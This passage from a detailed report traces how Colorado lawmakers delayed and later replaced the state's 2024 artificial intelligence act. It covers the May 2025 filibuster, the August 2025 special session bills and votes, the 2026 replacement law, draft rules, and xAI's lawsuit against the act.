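On Wednesday, House Republicans lodged a formal protest over the interruption, calling it "a hostile eviction" that undermined the institution. They were defending Titone's right to speak, even though all but one of the Republicans present had voted against killing the bill she was filibustering. McCluskie replied that the House rules have gaps and that the constitution requires a journal entry for each calendar day. The day's business had been about to run past midnight. She said she would not have interrupted a member in other circumstances and asked the House to let the protest appear in its journal. Members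 agreed 63–1, with Stephen Woodrow, a Denver Democrat, voting no.

### Whether three more votes would have been enough

If three members had switched sides, Duran's motion would have passed 33–31, and the bill would almost certainly have stayed alive past midnight. The House would have had time to vote on the report immediately, since members had finished voting on both H.001 and H.002 by 11:52. The report would very likely have passed, given that 46 members voted against H.001.

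On Wednesday the bill would have needed 33 votes to pass the House, a majority of its 65 members. Some of the 46 may have cared more about the discovery provision than the delay, but the bill could have lost 13 of them and still passed. Titone could have tried to filibuster again, but this time she would have had to fill most of a day, and House leaders could have asked for another limit on debate.

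The delay would have been much harder to pass in the Senate. The Senate had passed the bill without the delay, so it would have had to accept the House's changes and then pass the amended bill again, with at least 18 of 35 votes. It would also have had to accept the broad title that it had voted 19–16 to narrow the day before. Rodriguez had killed his own bill rather than move even a short delay. As majority leader, he had a large say in what the Senate took up and when, and on the last day he could have stopped the bill by not bringing it up in time.

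The delay had some support in the Senate. On Monday, all three Republicans on the Senate committee had backed a January 2027 start, and one of them, Mark Baisley, was a prime sponsor of SB 25-322. If all twelve Republican senators had supported the delay, it would have needed only six Democrats to pass. Polis, Weiser and the other Democrats who signed Monday's letter might have found those six, but they would have had only one day to do it, and their own majority leader was against them. The full Senate never voted on the delay, so its chances there are hard to judge, but they were clearly worse than in the House.

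## How the August 2025 special session moved the date

Three months after the May attempt failed, Polis called lawmakers back to Denver, mainly to repair the state budget. President Donald Trump had signed H.R. 1, a federal tax and spending law, on 4 July. Colorado bases its income tax on federal taxable income, so the new federal deductions immediately cut state revenue. Polis estimated in his executive order calling the session that the state would lose more than $1.2 billion in the current fiscal year and run a $783 million deficit (Colorado House of Representatives, *Journal of the House of Representatives*, 2025). Press figures for the gap ranged from $750 million in KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) to $1 billion in Axios' *Colorado's special session ends in acrimony over AI, harassment claim* (2025).

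A special session can consider only the subjects the governor lists. Polis listed the AI act, asking for "adjustments and reductions" to its effects on businesses and on state and local governments. He estimated that complying would cost state agencies nearly $5 million a year, and said they would need extra money in the current fiscal year because the act was due to take effect in February. The yearly cost was less than 1 percent of the deficit, so the budget does little to explain why he listed the act. He also wrote that time was running short, and asked lawmakers to simplify the act and consider giving people longer to comply, both of which he had wanted before H.R. 1 became law.

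Representative Michael Carter, a Democrat who also sat on Aurora's school board, said the district had warned him that complying with the act would cost it $1.5 million, according to Wilson's *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*. That is almost a third of Polis's annual figure for all state agencies, which suggests that the two estimates rest on very different assumptions. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora also asked lawmakers to stop the act from taking effect in February, fearing that it would keep companies and jobs away, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025).

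Rodriguez thought a special session was the wrong place for the subject. He said he had been ready to work on it all summer and bring a bill as soon as the 2026 session opened.

### The four bills

Lawmakers introduced four bills on the AI act when the session opened on Thursday, 21 August.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Original proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 25B-004 | Rodriguez and Titone | Replace the act with disclosure duties and make developers and deployers share liability | Became the delay to 30 June 2026 |
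| SB 25B-008 | Baisley | Repeal the act and affirm that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a business uses | Died in a Senate committee on 21 August |
| HB 25B-1008 | Lindstedt and Carter | Replace most of the act with a duty to disclose AI and rely on existing consumer and anti-discrimination law | Became a delay to October 2026, which did not become law |
| HB 25B-1009 | Ron Weinberg | Limit the act to employment and public safety, with delays and exemptions | Died in a House committee on 21 August |

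Both Republican bills died on the first day. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025) shows that a committee heard Baisley's repeal and killed it, 3–2, in about ten minutes. The other two bills came from Democrats. Industry backed HB 25B-1008 and consumer advocates backed SB 25B-004, according to Serena Oduro's *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025). Oduro works for the research institute Data & Society and testified for SB 25B-004.

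Rodriguez and Titone's bill would have required developers to give deployers certain information about their systems. Deployers would have had to tell people about decisions that a system made or influenced, and let them correct the data it used. According to the Colorado General Assembly summary, the bill covered systems that used "data analytics" to assist or inform a decision. Weiser had complained in May that the 2024 act might already be that broad.

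The most contentious provision made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that resulted from the deployer's use of a system. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from either company, and the one that pays has to pursue the other for its share. A developer could therefore have ended up paying for harm that was mostly its customer's fault, especially if the customer had no money.

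Lindstedt and Carter's bill would have required much less. After a House committee amended it on the first day, a chatbot that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a person would have had to disclose that it was AI only if the consumer asked. The 2024 act required this disclosure even if the consumer didn't ask.

The committee that had killed the revision in May heard SB 25B-004 the same day. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025), 26 witnesses supported the bill, 14 asked for amendments, three opposed it and two were neutral. Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO had been neutral on the May revision but supported this bill. AARP, Consumer Reports and the ACLU of Colorado also supported it.

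TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the school executives' association were among those asking for amendments. The information technology and economic development offices in Polis's administration also asked for changes. The Colorado Independent AI Coalition opposed the bill outright. The committee advanced the amended bill 4–3, with every Republican voting no.

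### May, October or June

SB 25B-004 originally kept the February start for its new disclosure duties. Committee amendments moved the date to May 2026 and shifted more of the burden from deployers to developers, according to LexisNexis' *Possible Changes Coming to CO AI Law & More* (2025).

On Friday, Lindstedt and Carter gave up on rewriting the act. The House Appropriations Committee voted 8–3, with support from both parties, to replace their bill with a delay to October 2026. Lindstedt said the policy was too hard to settle in a special session. Carter wanted school districts to be able to prepare over the summer, when they would not be busy with graduation or curriculum.

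Titone proposed May 2026 instead. She argued that this would leave the rest of 2025 and a regular session for negotiations and keep everyone involved in them. She said October was "just too much slack." She had made a similar argument on the House floor in May, when her alternative was 14 April.

The 2026 session was due to end on 13 May. If the act had taken effect at the start of that month, lawmakers would have had to pass any revision early or negotiate with the act already in force. Supporters of the May date were trying to keep pressure on the negotiators. Those who preferred October wanted companies to know the final rules well before they had to follow them, and that date would have given businesses more than four months after the session to prepare.

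### From a rewrite to a delay

Rodriguez's rewrite stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee on Friday but moved again over the weekend. By Sunday night, leading Democrats were telling colleagues they had the framework of a deal. Consumer advocates and some technology companies had tentatively agreed to it, KUNC reported.

Rodriguez had made at least one substantial concession. According to Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, Rodriguez dropped a requirement that deployers give anyone who received an adverse decision a list of the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced it. But during the Senate debate he also removed safe harbors, which would have protected companies from the bill's shared liability in some circumstances. Simon, whose article strongly favors the act, blames this change for breaking the deal. Rodriguez later withdrew the change, but too late to bring the industry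 back.

On Monday, 25 August, Rodriguez replaced the whole rewrite with a delay to 30 June 2026. "It became impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone," he told the Senate. The Senate passed the bill that day. The final text changed the start date throughout the 2024 act but left its duties as they were.

June 30 was a compromise between May and October, and the first of Rodriguez's proposed dates to fall after a full regular session. It was also the last day of the state's fiscal year, so the delay moved almost all the agencies' compliance costs into the next budget. That fit the session's focus on the deficit, although Rodriguez did not publicly give it as his reason for choosing the date.

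Rodriguez may also have wanted to keep the House from choosing a later date. The House committee had backed October three days earlier, and he could no longer offer his rewrite as an alternative. When SB 25B-004 left the Senate, its title covered only "measures effective no later than June 30, 2026." To add an October start, House members would have had to change the title or argue that the new date fit it.

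Titone took her name off the bill on Monday night. "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," she said. Five of the twelve senators sponsoring the delay were Republicans, including Minority Leader Cleave Simpson and Baisley, who four days earlier had proposed repealing the act. Representative Jennifer Bacon, a Denver Democrat, sponsored the bill in the House.

The House first voted for an amendment that would have delayed the act until 1 October, Privacy World reported. On 26 August, it accepted the June date and passed SB 25B-004 by 48–14. Most of the opposition in the two chambers came from a small group of Democrats, including Titone, according to Stateside's *Colorado Special Session Takeaways*. Polis signed the bill on 28 August.

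The bill included a petition clause like the one Zokaie had added in May, so the bill could not take effect until late November 2025. No referendum stopped it, and the act did not take effect in February.

### Who blocked a compromise

Rodriguez and Titone blamed the largest technology companies. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." Titone said the companies had wanted unreasonable influence over the drafting. Oduro also blamed the collapse on industry pressure, particularly over developers' responsibility for the effects of their systems.

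Business leaders said the session had been too rushed to produce a good law. Loren Furman, who led the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, thanked Rodriguez for allowing more time "instead of pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process." Carter agreed that lawmakers should not hurry. Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association said the extra months would let them work together on practical solutions.

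Both explanations are partly right. Developers had reason to resist paying for their customers' violations, and Rodriguez had removed some of their protection during the negotiations. But companies that disliked the deal also had little reason to accept it, because they were likely to get something close to what they wanted if the talks failed. A House committee had already approved a delay with no new duties, which Polis and technology leaders preferred.

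Simon quotes an Axios Denver analysis of state records, which found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill. Amazon, large health care companies and a coalition of technology executives each hired more than one. Simon treats all 150 as industry lobbyists, which is probably an overstatement, because the register for the May revision also included unions and consumer groups, and the Axios count covers "organizations" as well as companies.

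Observers disagreed about who had won. Axios declared the industry the winner in its headline, *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025). Simon replied that the industry had not removed any of the act's duties, and that the act's supporters had already been offering a three-month delay. He was right about the duties, but he called the final delay four months when it was nearly five. He also said the political climate had turned against the industry, but the 2026 session did not bear this out.

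### How the procedure differed from May's

In May, supporters of a delay had to attach it to a bill about the attorney general and defend its doubtful fit with the bill's title. They did not need an unrelated bill in August, because Polis had made the AI act an official subject of the special session and SB 25B-004 was about that act from the beginning.

The calendar was still tight. SB 25B-004 passed second reading in the Senate on Sunday, third reading there on Monday and the House on Tuesday, the three-day minimum for a Colorado bill. But the special session had no fixed last day, so Titone could have kept lawmakers in Denver longer by filibustering but could not have killed the bill by talking until midnight. House leaders had also suspended several rules on the first day, so members could amend bills substantively on third reading with the House's permission, reconsider a vote by a simple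 majority, and vote on Senate changes without 24 hours' notice.

The larger difference was that Rodriguez went through with a delay. In May he had never moved his own amendment for a short one. On 25 August he turned another failing rewrite into a delay with a later date, so the Senate no longer had to act against its own majority leader.

House support for a delay may not have grown much by August. In May, 46 members had voted against killing the bill that contained the delay, and in August, 48 voted to pass a delay. These were different questions, but the votes suggest that a delay already had enough support in the House in May, if its supporters could get it to a final vote.

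### The 2026 replacement

Lawmakers used the extra time to replace the act. Polis formed a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders, whose framework became SB 26-189. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the bill passed in less than two weeks, by 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. It set a new start date of 1 January 2027, the date Lindstedt had sought for most of the act in May 2025. Businesses must tell people when they use automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes how, after an adverse outcome, businesses must explain the technology's role in plain language and tell people how to correct inaccurate data. People can also ask for a human review. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that the liability dispute ended in a compromise, under which developers and deployers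 share liability based on fault in state discrimination cases, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended.

Rodriguez, who sponsored the bill, said that "everybody lost and everybody won" and that the bill kept consumer protections, though fewer than he would have liked. Saunders called it "meaningful progress," and Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) listed it among the business community's major wins. Forseth, speaking for a coalition of labor and consumer groups, called the bill "a good first step" and welcomed a way to hold developers accountable for discrimination. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for it but said it did "nowhere near enough" and wanted consumers to be able to sue.

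Businesses soon asked for more time again. In draft rules of 6 October 2026, the attorney general kept the January date and promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that the promise was not binding. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on the Chamber's behalf for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or a grace period or staggered deadlines instead. At the same stage, EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

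A lawsuit may give businesses some of that time anyway. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 act, arguing among other things that its discrimination provisions violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to change what their models produce. The U.S. Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). At the request of xAI and the attorney general, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) suspended enforcement of the act and of any replacement passed that session. The attorney general cannot pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within fourteen days afterward. xAI can file that request until 28 days after final rules are adopted. The new law's duties still begin on 1 January 2027, but the attorney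 general can enforce them from that day only if the court rules by 17 December 2026.
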